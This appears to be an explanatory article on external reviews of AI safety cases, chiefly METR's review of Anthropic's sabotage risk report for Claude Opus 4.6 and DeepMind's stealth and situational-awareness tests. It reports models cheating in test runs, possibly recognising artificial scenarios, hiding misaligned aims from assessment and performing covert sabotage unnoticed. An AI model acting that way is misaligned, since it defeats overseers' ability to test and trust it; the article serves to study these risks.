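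DeepMind's later publications fit the exploratory reading. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the same argument and tests to the next model as an additional way of assessing risk. In it, DeepMind describes research on the approach as nascent and says it does not yet tie the results to explicit criteria for accepting risk. Gemini 3 Pro passed three of eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still has a level for stealth and situational awareness, but calls it "tracked", whereas the levels for AI research are "critical". DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review.

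### A review with more access

Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 argues that there is a "very low but not negligible" risk that the model's misaligned actions would substantially enable a catastrophe. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with that conclusion in March 2026, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) finds serious weaknesses in the evidence.

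METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. It accepted that Anthropic's assessment of the model's aims had found no evidence of dangerous ones, but marked its view "uncertain" on the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from the assessment. Similarly, in the DeepMind review, the evidence supported a claim about what the tests found much better than a claim about what the model could do.

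One of METR's two major objections concerns the sensitivity of that assessment. Models can probably recognise artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the results. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it might have missed more. In its own measurements, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and the previous model in five, though it had used different equipment and checks for the two models.

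The other objection is that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Five of them had originally answered differently. Three had thought it likely and two had thought it already possible, but they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR points out that the follow-up may have pressured them, which is a good reason to prefer their first answers, or at least to report both. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a review that spring of another Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

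METR also relied on field experience. In its summary of the review, it says it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. This is fair evidence about abilities that users would notice and talk about, but much weaker evidence about covert sabotage, because nobody would know to report it if it succeeded.

METR had far better access than the team reviewing DeepMind's case. It read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. The answers settled three objections and made a fourth less serious. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably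 performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review after two weeks, and Anthropic revised the report in response. In its updated review, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones but kept both major objections.

In return for this access, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. METR says that Anthropic's checks led only to the rewording of one minor point, and that the passages missing from the public report did not greatly influence its conclusions. It also says that it wants future agreements to cover only the removal of sensitive details. Readers can check most of the DeepMind review against published papers, but they have to rely on METR's account of the objections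 that Anthropic settled in private.
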